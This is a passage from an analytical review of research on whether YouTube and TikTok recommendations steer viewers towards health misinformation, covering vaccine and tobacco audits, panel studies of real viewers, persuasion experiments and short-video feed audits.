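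| Videos by anti-vaccine "experts" | 551 | 40 | 25 | 4.5% |

The crawls from searches mostly led to videos from government agencies, hospitals and universities. The two crawls from anti-vaccine videos mostly led to videos by individuals and news media. The counts of anti-vaccine videos in these two crawls probably include the 16 conspiracy videos and eight "expert" videos they started from, so recommendations may have added as few as 20 and 17. False claims on other health subjects were more common, appearing in 41% and 46% of the other health videos in these crawls, compared with 1% and 2% in the crawls from searches.

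Tang and colleagues also concluded that people who watch a pro-vaccine video have a relatively high chance of being recommended an anti-vaccine one. In the two crawls from anti-vaccine videos, the odds of a link to an anti-vaccine video were 9 and 12 times as high for pro-vaccine videos as for the rest. But their networks did not record the direction of links, so a link from a conspiracy video to a hospital's video counted the same as a link back. Because the crawls started from anti-vaccine videos, many of these links probably ran from the anti-vaccine video to the pro-vaccine one. The odds show that the two kinds of video were linked, but not which one led to the other.

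The vaccine crawls differ partly because researchers made them at different times. Song and Gruzd's crawl came before YouTube began demoting borderline videos, and the others came after YouTube announced the change.

The studies also differed in their starting points and labels. The effect of the starting point is clearest within Tang and colleagues' study, where everything else was the same. In their crawls from anti-vaccine videos, Tang and colleagues counted any vaccine video without misinformation as pro-vaccine, which would include many that Song and Gruzd called neutral.

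### A game that starts at the World Health Organization

Between December 2021 and August 2022, Ng, Pham and Luengo-Oroz used a game to study whether YouTube's recommendations lead from reliable health videos to misleading ones, as described in *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Players started from a 38-second World Health Organization (WHO) video about the typical side effects of COVID-19 vaccines and tried to reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible, using only YouTube's recommendations. At each step, they clicked on the video that looked most likely to oppose vaccines or encourage hesitancy.

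One group of players was made up of 33 public health professionals on a WHO course about misinformation and volunteers from the United Nations. The other was 80 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid $5 each. Players saved the first five pages they visited, with at least 20 recommendations per page. For comparison, the researchers made 40 runs through the API and 40 with browsers that had no history, following the top recommendation for ten steps in each run.

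| | WHO course and UN | Paid workers | API | Browsers with no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 33 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Steps recorded | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommendations collected | 3,652 | 7,422 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Found no anti-vaccine video in five clicks | 29 | 64 | – | – |
| Pro-vaccine share by the last step | about 40% | slightly lower | 10–20% | under 10% |

Across the players' pages, the average share of anti-vaccine videos stayed below 6% at every step. The pro-vaccine share rose from 22.5% beside the WHO video to about 40% for the health professionals and UN volunteers. By the end of the automated runs, about 90% of the recommendations were unrelated to vaccines.

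The players' failures suggest that the true anti-vaccine share was well below 6%. With five pages of 20 recommendations, each player had 100 chances to find an anti-vaccine video. If 5% of recommendations had been anti-vaccine and evenly spread, more than 99% of players would have had at least one on their pages (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994). But only 20% of the paid workers reported finding one. If players had spotted every anti-vaccine video, a share of about 0.2% would have produced that result.

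Players probably missed some anti-vaccine videos, and many were unsure whether a video they had watched was one. Anti-vaccine videos may also have clustered on a few pages. Errors by the software that labelled the recommendations are another likely reason for the gap. Its accuracy was 72%, and its published scores imply that more than a third of the videos it flagged as anti-vaccine in tests were not. The software might also have missed some anti-vaccine videos, since their creators use coded phrases to avoid detection, as Ng and colleagues note.

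The label also covered more than misinformation. It included any video that mainly opposed vaccine mandates or encouraged delaying vaccination, such as a Sky News item about a doctor who declined the vaccine but said she was not against vaccines in general. Some of the videos behind the 6% would not count as misleading under most definitions.

### A drift towards popular videos

Ng and colleagues compared YouTube's behaviour to a "blockbuster" strategy of keeping people watching by recommending videos that have already done well. The unrelated videos recommended most often to the health professionals and UN volunteers included a University of California lecture on sugar with 22 million views and an explanation of attention deficit disorder with 8 million. Videos recommended in the automated runs were usually longer and more popular than those recommended to the players.

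Chandio and colleagues found the opposite, a drift towards less popular videos. This may be because their accounts had watch histories, which gave YouTube more data for its recommendations than an empty browser did.

Recommendations on Shorts drifted in a similar way to those in Ng's automated runs, at least for politics. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* describes a test that started from more than 2,100 short videos and simulated 50 recommendations from each. When the starting video was about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea, the recommendations tended to move towards cheerful entertainment.

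When recommendations move away from vaccines, the videos they lead to may still be unreliable. Ng and colleagues classed every video as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, neutral or irrelevant, and "irrelevant" included all other health subjects. One of the three irrelevant videos that YouTube recommended most often to the paid workers was "Excess deaths, the data - Athletes who die suddenly of heart disease", by John Campbell, a retired nurse educator whose channel has often spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The title doesn't show whether the video was misleading, and the study's categories didn't separate misleading videos on other health subjects from reliable ones.

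### What motivated players can show

The game is a strong test of the rabbit hole claim because its players are trying to find anti-vaccine videos. If they mostly fail, people with similar watch histories who click casually should find even fewer. The players also used their own accounts, whereas crawls show what YouTube recommends to a viewer with no watch history.

But the players' viewing histories may have contributed to their failure. The 33 health professionals and UN volunteers had probably watched public health videos on YouTube before. Someone who had watched a few videos about vaccine injuries might have found an anti-vaccine video beside the same WHO clip. The result also depends on that one clip, and all the players spoke English. Ng and colleagues suggest that YouTube may police vaccine claims less effectively in other languages.

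The rise in pro-vaccine videos is hard to interpret. YouTube may have steered players towards reliable information as they searched. Or players may have clicked on debunking videos by mistake, because their titles often share words with the videos they debunk, and then been recommended more of them. The study also can't separate the effect of watch history from that of the clicks, since the players chose videos deliberately and the scripts did not. Researchers could have separated the two by having empty browsers repeat each player's clicks, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues later did with political videos.

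YouTube had also promised in 2021, shortly before the game began, to remove false claims about approved vaccines. A recommender can't suggest a deleted video, so players may have failed because of the removals rather than the ranking. Viewers benefit either way, but the cause matters for judging whether the recommender itself favours such videos.

The same game might be easier today. According to Tizzani and Mejova, YouTube phased out its stricter pandemic rules in 2023, and only about 2% of the vaccine videos they tracked from November 2024 were later taken down.

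### From anti-smoking videos to nicotine

A study by Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking organisation, published in *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* in April 2026, found more movement from reliable videos to doubtful ones. The researchers used 66 popular search queries about e-cigarettes, nicotine, cigarillos and nicotine pouches to find 671 seed videos. They then used Google's API to collect the recommendations beside each one, repeating the procedure five times. This gave them 5,182 pairs of a seed and a recommended video, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *YouTube* (2026). YouTube removed the API's recommendation function in 2023, so the data probably date from that year or earlier.

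Truth Initiative reports in *YouTube recommendations expose viewers to pro-tobacco content* that 13.3% of the recommendations beside anti-tobacco videos were for pro-tobacco ones, while 10.4% of those beside pro-tobacco videos were for anti-tobacco ones. It estimates that 1.9 to 3.2 million viewers would click from an anti-tobacco video to a pro-tobacco one, and 1.5 to 2.4 million would click the other way. The two ranges overlap, and the researchers based them on typical click rates without observing any viewers.

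The difference between 13.3% and 10.4% may be due to chance. The published percentages match counts of about 76 out of 570 and 64 out of 617. If each recommendation were independent of the others, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. Recommendations from repeated requests for the same seeds are not independent, so the probability is probably higher.

Most of the pro-tobacco videos recommended beside anti-tobacco ones also came from one person. People who described themselves as medical or public health experts made 81.6% of these videos, and a single podcaster with two channels made 95.2% of the experts' share, or about 78% of the total. Without the podcaster's videos, the rate would fall from 13.3% to about 3%, well below the rate in the other direction.

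The path could still do harm, because someone trying to stop smoking could easily take the podcaster for a reliable source. But the study seems to have detected YouTube's treatment of one popular creator more than a general tendency to recommend tobacco videos. A crawl from different seeds, or one made after YouTube changed its treatment of those two channels, might find almost nothing.

The labels recorded whether a video favoured tobacco or nicotine, not whether its claims were false. A video can recommend nicotine pouches to smokers without making a false claim. The study also covered only one recommendation step, so it measured something like *a* for tobacco but not whether the share would grow with further clicks.

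### Two simulated mothers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested recommendations using accounts for invented people. ISD's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024) summarizes four investigations, each comparing accounts that differed in one respect. In *Mommy Vlogger Personas*, Bhatnagar (2024) created two accounts for 40-year-old women in Delaware who liked videos by mothers about family life. Each account watched about 95 minutes of video over five days. The only difference was that one watched the left-leaning news channel MSNBC and the other the right-leaning Fox News.

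On the second day, both accounts searched for "natural immunity for children" and watched the first result, a John Campbell video that made up 31% of their total viewing time. A program then recorded each account's home feed every six hours for a month, probably in February and March 2023, judging by the dates in the titles of recommended videos.

The left-leaning account received 445 different videos and the right-leaning account received 342. Among the videos that appeared more than once, Campbell's made up 7 of 87 on the left-leaning account and 8 of 78 on the right-leaning one. The left-leaning account also received his video "More vaccinated deaths than unvaccinated deaths from covid (US)". By then most American adults had been vaccinated, so vaccinated people could make up most covid deaths (58% in August 2022) even though unvaccinated people were dying at five times the rate.

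This path began in search, when a parent typed a neutral-sounding phrase and YouTube put Campbell's video at the top. The home feed then offered more videos from the same channel. None of the videos by mothers led to Campbell's. The test is therefore evidence that one misleading creator could reach a parent through search and stay on the home feed, which is closer to a filter bubble than to a rabbit hole.

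Bhatnagar had no account that skipped the Campbell video, so the test can't show how often Campbell's videos would have appeared anyway. The differences between the two accounts are even less certain because there was only one account for each kind of viewer. YouTube offered both accounts many other videos on medicine and dieting, such as guides to spotting cancer symptoms, but Bhatnagar sorted these by subject and did not check most for accuracy.

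### The 2022 review of YouTube studies

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, screened 1,187 studies of YouTube's recommendations and included 23. They judged that 14 of these implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. A study could implicate the recommender if it led from a harmless channel to a problematic video, or from one problematic video to another, which is a filter bubble. Some of the 14 may therefore show only a filter bubble, although people often cite them as evidence of a rabbit hole.

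Nine of the 23 studies found evidence for a filter bubble. One study of videos unsuitable for children found that moves from safe to unsafe videos were rare and moves between unsafe videos were common (a small *a* and a large *b*). But one simulation led from reliable sources to extreme and unscientific videos, and another study found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism.

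The review's count also depends on how it classified studies with mixed evidence. It listed Hussein and colleagues among the 14, although their vaccine accounts received very few anti-vaccine recommendations. Of the two studies that focused on vaccines, it counted Song and Gruzd's 2017 crawl as implicating YouTube and the same group's 2020 crawl as mixed.

Yesilada and Lewandowsky did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured different things. They assumed that all the studies were of equal quality, so a crawl without any watch history counted as much as a study of real viewers. Only four of the 23 studies accounted for personalisation. Yesilada and Lewandowsky acknowledge this and say researchers often don't know whether real people would follow the recommendation paths they found.

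The review's literature search took place in November and December 2020, so it leaves out Ng and colleagues' game and most of the experiments with bots that copy real viewers. Most studies at the time used crawls, which are good at finding paths that exist. That evidence supports the review's conclusion that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content", but the number of studies on each side can't show how often a viewer who starts with a hospital's video ends up at a video promoting a false cure.

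## What real viewers are shown, choose and come to believe

Crawls, games and automated accounts record what YouTube offers under conditions that researchers set. They don't show how many people come across misleading health videos in ordinary use, whether those people watch them, or whether watching changes what they think or do. Researchers need records of real viewers to answer the first two questions, and experiments to answer the third.

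### How researchers record real people

Researchers can recruit people from paid survey panels and pay them to install a browser extension that records the pages they open. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues did this with 1,181 Americans between 21 July and 31 December 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). Their extension also saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations beside the video, so they could compare what the up-next list offered with what people chose. Ordinary browsing records don't allow this comparison. They collected 8.3 million recommendations. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox, so it missed viewing on phones.

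The survey company YouGov questioned 4,000 people for the study, and the share who installed the extension differed between groups. It was 39% in a nationally representative group of 2,000, 31% among 1,000 heavy YouTube users, and under 10% among 1,000 people who had earlier expressed strong racial resentment or hostility towards women. The people most likely to watch extremist channels were the least likely to install it, though some may have used another browser. Weighting can correct for the number of people missing from each group, but not for differences between those who install the extension and those who refuse. A health study would probably have the same problem with people who distrust doctors and universities.

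Data donation avoids some of these gaps. People download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers, so the record includes viewing on phones and can go back months. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), researchers paid TikTok users $15 for files covering 170 to 450 days. They inferred the watch time for most videos and compared it with each video's length. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), 107 people supplied 4.2 million TikTok views, or about 40,000 each, but 430 had signed up. The researchers never heard back from 203 of them, probably because of privacy worries, and rejected 80 of the files they received.

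YouTube users can export their watch history, which lists the videos they watched but not the ones YouTube offered and they ignored. Researchers can use it to measure exposure, but it is weak evidence about the recommender.

A lighter method is to ask people to save a few pages by hand, as the players did in the game that started from a World Health Organization video. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* found that these real users' recommendations varied far more than those collected by scripts. Between 41% and 46% of the videos on the players' pages were distinct, compared with 23% for browsers with no history and 10% for YouTube's API. Some of that variety came from the players' different clicks, but it is still a reason to doubt that a browser with no history can represent a real user.

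### Who watches fringe political channels

Chen and colleagues studied politics rather than health. They used other scholars' lists to identify "alternative" channels (roughly what others call anti-woke) and extremist channels (what others call far-right). Over about four months, 15.4% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched one from an extremist channel. These videos made up 3.0% and 0.5%, respectively, of everything participants watched on YouTube.

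About 1.7% of the 1,181 participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time on extremist ones. These groups are roughly 20 people and seven people, so the percentages are imprecise, and the confidence intervals reach about 5%.

People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel supplied 93% of the views of such channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. Subscribers to alternative channels watched them for an average of 62 minutes a week, compared with 12 seconds for non-subscribers who had watched at least one such video.

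Links from outside YouTube also mattered, though less than the study's title suggests. Viewers had been on another website just before 52% of the views of alternative videos and 47% of the views of extremist ones, but the share was also about 41% for videos from mainstream news channels and for those from all other channels. Extremist videos stood out because 9% of their views followed a visit to an alternative social network such as Gab or 4chan.

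Much as in the crawls of vaccine videos, few up-next recommendations led from ordinary videos to fringe ones, but many led from one fringe video to another. Beside an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations were for other alternative videos. Recommendations for fringe channels were very rare beside mainstream news and other videos, which made up 96% of viewing.

To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues set four conditions. Each row of the table adds one to those above it.

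| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

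The 3% figure means that YouTube's up-next list rarely introduced anyone to fringe channels, but 3% of American adults would be about eight million people over four months.

The researchers call their figures a lower bound, and their data support that. About a fifth of the views of alternative videos came straight after another alternative video. These views made up 0.6% of all viewing, more than three times the 0.17% in the first row. Some may have come from playlists or bookmarks, but some may have come from recommendations that the strict count missed. The conditions also exclude anyone who had subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. The extension began recording 18 months after YouTube promised to demote borderline videos, so it could not detect people whom the older system had already drawn in.

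*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by the team that later built the counterfactual bots, covered that older system using the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Its panel was over 250 times the size of Chen and colleagues', but the records did not include the recommendations people saw. Between 36% and 41% of the views of anti-woke and far-right videos came from outside YouTube, and 36% to 39% came from another video. The researchers found no general drift towards such videos over time or within a session. This suggests that even before 2019 most viewers already had these tastes when they arrived, although the records can't show what had formed those tastes.

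Neither study labelled health videos, and viewing of misleading health videos could be less concentrated than viewing of extremist politics. A viewer has to seek out a white nationalist channel, whereas John Campbell's health channel had 2.5 million subscribers in 2022, many of whom probably had no fixed views on vaccines when they subscribed. Only a panel study that labels each video could show whether health viewing is less concentrated.

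### Videos that volunteers regretted

For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation asked people to install an extension and flag videos, on any subject, that they wished they had not watched. The project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and collected 3,362 reports from 91 countries. Of the 37,380 people who installed the extension, only 1,662 (about 4%) submitted reports.

Mozilla's most quoted finding is that 71% of its volunteers' reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. By itself, this is not evidence against the recommender. If recommendations drive about 70% of viewing, as YouTube's Neal Mohan said in 2018, they would account for about that share of reports even if recommended videos were no worse than the rest. More usefully, Mozilla also compared rates and found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But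 people who search have chosen a subject and know roughly what they will get, so they may regret fewer of the videos they watch even if the videos are equally good.

Research assistants at the University of Exeter judged that, under YouTube's own guidelines, only 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. About a third of these were misinformation, or roughly 4% of all reports. This category mixed politics with COVID-19, the only health subject that Mozilla counted separately. Mozilla acknowledges that the assistants were not experts on misinformation.

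Mozilla's volunteers reported regretted videos at a 60% higher rate in countries where English is not a primary language, and reports about the pandemic were especially common in languages other than English. This fits the suspicion of the vaccine game's designers that YouTube polices such claims less well outside English. In 43% of the cases where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, the regretted recommendation was unrelated to it, so watch history can't easily explain those recommendations.

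Volunteer reports are useful for finding failures that researchers would not think to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common misleading health videos are. Viewers report only videos they recognise as bad, so someone who believes in a false cancer cure has no reason to report the video promoting it.

### Dubious health websites and age

Ben Lyons and colleagues published the best recent figures on exposure to health misinformation in *Nature Aging* in February 2026, and the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* summarises the study. The researchers tracked more than 1,000 American adults for four weeks, probably in late 2023, and recorded about nine million page visits, including 500,000 to YouTube videos. They identified 1,055 health websites and judged 78 of them to have low credibility.

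Only 13% of participants visited any of the 78 sites, and those visits made up 3% of all health-related browsing. The top 10% of participants accounted for more than three quarters of the visits, which is almost guaranteed when 13% made all of them. Even if all the visitors had made the same number of visits, the top 10% of participants would have accounted for 10/13 of them, or 77%.

The 3% is an average, and the share was higher among the 13% who visited dubious sites. If they did as much health browsing per person as everyone else, dubious sites would make up about 23% of their health browsing (3 divided by 0.13). If they did twice as much, the share would be about 13%.

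Older adults had more exposure than younger ones. They also read more about health in general, but a much higher share of their health browsing went to dubious sites. Consumers of right-leaning news had more exposure too. According to the university's summary, which gives no percentages by age group, age made far less difference than it does for dubious political content. Lyons suggests that people get less enjoyment and less sense of belonging to a team from false health claims than from political ones.

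Older adults may also find such claims harder to recognise. *Age Variation Among US Adults’ Social Media Experiences and Beliefs* found in a national survey that people aged 50 to 74 were more likely than younger adults to agree strongly that they have difficulty detecting health falsehoods on social media. The difference could come from ageing or from growing up without the internet, and the survey can't separate the two.

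Visitors to the dubious sites mostly typed in the address or clicked through from similar sites, and the researchers saw little sign that Google's search engine or Facebook had sent them. People who already believed false health claims were also more likely to visit. Subscribers to fringe channels show a similar pattern. These findings don't rule out amplification by YouTube, though, because the published percentages are for websites, not videos. YouTube can show a video to someone who has never heard of its maker, while a website has to attract its own visitors.

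In late 2023, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, showed 593 people 18 headlines about cancer, 12 of them accurate, and asked how accurate each one was. The participants had agreed to let YouGov track their browsing. After adjustment for age, education, personal history of cancer and other factors, each percentile lower in skill at judging the headlines was associated with a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the chance of having visited a dubious health site. Someone at the 25th percentile was therefore about 15 points more likely to have visited one than someone at the 75th.

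The quarter of participants who were worst at judging the headlines ranked themselves around the 60th percentile on average. But confidence did not predict visits once the researchers took actual skill into account. The people who see the most dubious health content seem to be those least able to recognise it, and so the least likely to use YouTube's controls against it. The data can't show whether poor judgement led people to the sites or the sites made their judgement worse.

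### People who are ill or frightened

Defenders of YouTube can point to these averages, but critics reply that they are the wrong measure because harm depends on what a patient sees in the weeks after a diagnosis. Evidence on political videos shows that both can be right. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, recommendations from problematic channels were rare, yet up to 40% of the accounts with the most right-wing histories received at least one.

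General panels are too small to test the critics' reply. About two million Americans, or roughly 0.75% of adults, are diagnosed with cancer each year. A panel the size of Chen and colleagues', followed for the same median of 133 days, would include about three people diagnosed during the study. If one of them spent every evening watching videos about false cures, the panel's average would hardly change.

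Turner, King and colleagues (2025) recruited people with cancer for *Evaluating the Feasibility of Web-Monitoring Methodology for Measuring Exposure to Online Cancer Misinformation*. They adapted commercial monitoring software to take a screenshot whenever one of 61 chosen words about cancer appeared on a participant's computer screen. Between October 2022 and August 2023, 56 people completed a first survey. Only 19 tried to install the software, seven of them needed live technical help, and 17 completed the 30 days of monitoring.

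The monitoring worked well on search engines and ordinary websites. It recorded searches such as "is there a permanent cure to cancer", which could lead to a video about a false cure. But it often failed to take screenshots on social media, and it did not cover phones, so participants had to remember to look up cancer on their computers. It took 41 screenshots in 30 days, with between none and 15 per person.

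Participants who finished said they were comfortable with the monitoring, but those who were uncomfortable had probably dropped out. Patients who are exhausted by treatment or have turned away from conventional medicine are less likely to spend an hour installing tracking software for a university hospital, so the people the critics worry about are the hardest to study. Donated watch histories may be more practical, since a patient could hand over the months before and after a diagnosis in one step and researchers could compare the two periods.

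### Whether misleading posts change intentions

*Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* notes that researchers need to distinguish seeing a claim from endorsing it or acting on it. People who watch anti-vaccine videos tend to oppose vaccines, but they may have opposed them before watching. To find out whether the videos changed their views, researchers have to randomly assign what people see.

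In *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,000 people in each country in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was on offer. Three quarters saw five pieces of misinformation that had recently circulated online, and the rest saw five pieces of factual information. All of them said, before and after seeing this material, whether they would take a vaccine.

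Among people who had said they would definitely take a COVID-19 vaccine, misinformation lowered intent by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, relative to factual posts. Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger declines. This is worrying for YouTube, where people who look like medical experts can talk for half an hour.

The experiment shows that a few misleading items can shift opinion about something new, as a COVID-19 vaccine was to most people in 2020. Patients with an unfamiliar diagnosis are in a similar position, but a parent who has argued about childhood vaccines for years may be harder to persuade. The participants had no choice about what they saw and answered immediately afterwards, so we can infer little from the result about people who would have scrolled past the items, or about whether the effect lasted until an appointment.

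The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people see the material:

total effect = number of viewers × average effect per viewer

Suppose 100,000 people watch a video with a false claim and it puts 3% of them, or 3,000 people, off vaccination. An accurate but alarming news report that put off only 0.5% of its viewers would affect 50,000 people if ten million watched it.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) applied this reasoning to Facebook in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they measured how headlines about vaccines changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. They then trained a model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Americans had seen on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the link's number of views.

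Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but they received only about 0.3% of the views. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines reached many more people, and their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. The most prominent, a *Chicago Tribune* report about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached more than 50 million people. Its facts were accurate, but its headline suggested that the vaccine was the cause.

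The figure of 46 applies to Facebook in those three months, and it assumes that a headline has the same effect in a news feed as in a survey. Even so, an audit of YouTube that counts only false claims could find little misinformation and miss the videos that do the most damage. For example, YouTube offered the left-leaning simulated mother John Campbell's "More vaccinated deaths than unvaccinated deaths from covid (US)", a title that could be true and still mislead. An audit should therefore record how many people a video reaches and what it implies, as well as whether its claims are false.

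### Short exposure to slanted recommendations

Neither of these experiments involved a recommender. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one on a website they built to look like YouTube, and reported the results in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. (They are not the team that tested YouTube's buttons.) They ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans between June 2021 and May 2024, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

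In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then picked the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and adjusted the mix. Half the participants got a balanced mix, with two videos from each side. The other half got a slanted mix, with three videos that shared the stance of the video they had just watched and one that opposed it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

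The slanted system changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Compared with people of the same leaning who used the balanced system, conservatives chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos and liberals chose 6 points more. The only significant shifts in policy views came in the third experiment, where conservatives moved by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05, both in a conservative direction. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

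These null results are informative because the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. They did find that moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. So the videos could persuade people a little, but changing the mix of recommendations added almost nothing.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning participants a sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences had no more effect than the constant ones. The researchers had to construct the escalation themselves because the real recommendations they collected from YouTube became slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

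The researchers considered studying vaccine scepticism but decided against it for ethical reasons, since they would have had to steer people towards false claims that could harm them. They also acknowledge that opinions may be easier to change on less prominent issues. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times, but far fewer have heard any argument about whether a supplement can replace chemotherapy. Loomba and colleagues' results suggest that opinions on such unfamiliar questions could change more.

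The experiments also could not detect strong effects on a few people. If 1% of viewers were highly susceptible and slanted recommendations moved each of them by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the average would move by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect.

### From minutes to months

People who watch misleading health videos for months get a much larger dose than anyone in these experiments. What that does to them depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose every video moves a viewer by *d*, and a fraction *s* of the accumulated effect survives until the next video. After many videos, the total effect approaches

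d / (1 − s)

If each video lowers the intention to vaccinate by one percentage point and only a fifth of the effect survives until the next one, the total never exceeds 1.25 points, however many videos the person watches. If nine tenths survives, the total approaches 10 points. The short experiment's results fit both outcomes because people answered the questions immediately after watching. This calculation assumes that the hundredth video is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely for someone who already agrees.

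Researchers could measure *s* fairly cheaply by questioning the same participants again after a week and a month. Measuring the effect of real viewing over months is harder, since no ethics committee would let them assign people to watch videos promoting false cures. They could instead randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to use a browser extension that hides all recommendations, or only those for misleading health videos. Researchers could then measure the effect of the recommendations by comparing the two groups' beliefs, screening appointments and vaccination records. The study would need many people who already watch such videos, and the panels suggest that most adults do not.

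## TikTok, short videos and other platforms

Most audits of YouTube record pages that offer a choice of videos. TikTok's For You feed and YouTube's Shorts feed instead play one video at a time, which changes what viewers do and what auditors can measure.

### When the next video starts by itself

Viewers of short-video feeds influence what comes next mainly by how long they watch each clip, rather than by picking from a list. In ten minutes, a viewer of 15-second clips gives the system 40 reactions, compared with one choice from someone who watches a single ten-minute video.

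Those reactions are harder to interpret than clicks. A nurse who finishes a clip about a fake cancer cure because it is appalling sends much the same signal as a patient who believes it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, such reactions would come mostly from system 1, which acts on impulse.

Short-video feeds also have no up-next list for auditors to record. On YouTube, an automated account can record 40 recommendations beside a video without watching any of them. In a feed, it sees one video at a time and has to watch or skip it to see the next. Even a quick skip is a signal to the algorithm, so auditors can't observe the feed without influencing it. But exposure is easier to measure in a feed. Every video the account records has started playing, so the share of misleading videos is closer to actual exposure than the share in an up-next list.

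### Lingering and skipping

Auditors have adapted by varying viewing time. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) did this for mental health videos on TikTok, using 30 accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases that ask for help, such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day. A language model took about seven seconds to judge whether each video concerned mental health, and the account then kept watching or moved on according to its instructions.

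| Instruction | Seconds on mental-health videos | Seconds on other videos | Mental-health share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linger on mental health | about 32 | about 7 | about 45% |
| Skip mental health | about 7 | about 32 | 11–13% |
| Treat all videos alike | 6–8 | 6–8 | 16–20% |

The accounts never liked a video or followed anyone, so 25 extra seconds per video were enough to more than double the share of mental-health videos in the feed. That share understates the effect, because at these viewing times an account that lingered spent nearly four fifths of its time on mental-health videos.

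The first day's search had little effect on how many such videos appeared, but it did affect what kind. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. Even accounts that skipped continued to receive some potentially harmful videos.

The researchers conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations, because the accounts that skipped still received mental-health videos a week later. That is uncertain, since there were no accounts that hadn't searched to compare them with. The model's labels were also rough, with F1 scores on a sample of 100 videos of 0.77 for spotting mental-health videos and 0.65 for harmful ones. "Harmful" included relentless positivity and encouragement to diagnose oneself as well as misinformation,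 so these results do not measure misleading health content separately.

An earlier audit supports the emphasis on viewing time. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of TikTok accounts through four sessions of 250 videos each. In each pair, one account watched some videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators. Watching for longer had the strongest effect, but the studies they were repeating had found that following creators mattered most.

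The researchers found a flaw in their comparison. When they requested the accounts' records under European privacy law, the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, so TikTok's recommender may never have received those signals. Auditors who use the website can rely on viewing time, but perhaps on little else.

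TikTok's feeds also vary a lot by chance. Mosnar and colleagues measured how similar the hashtags were in the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically and found an average similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier work. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers abandoned the audit there.

### Vaccine videos crowded out by cooking

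*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, published in March 2026, is the audit that comes closest to testing for filter bubbles on health topics. Its main test, in September 2025, used 32 accounts, eight for each of four topics. In each group, four accounts acted as supporters of a position (for vaccination, that vaccines are safe) and four as opponents. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 videos that matched its position, and then used the For You feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days. In the feed, it watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them. It treated cooking videos the same way, as a neutral interest, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

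Over the 15 days, TikTok showed the eight vaccine accounts 126 vaccine videos, or about one per account per day. The eight climate change accounts received six videos on their topic, the flat-Earth accounts 735 and the US politics accounts 5,117. Towards the end, cooking videos made up more than half of the vaccine accounts' feeds. The accounts that had started with anti-vaccine videos received only two vaccine videos on average, too few for the researchers to analyse the videos' stance.

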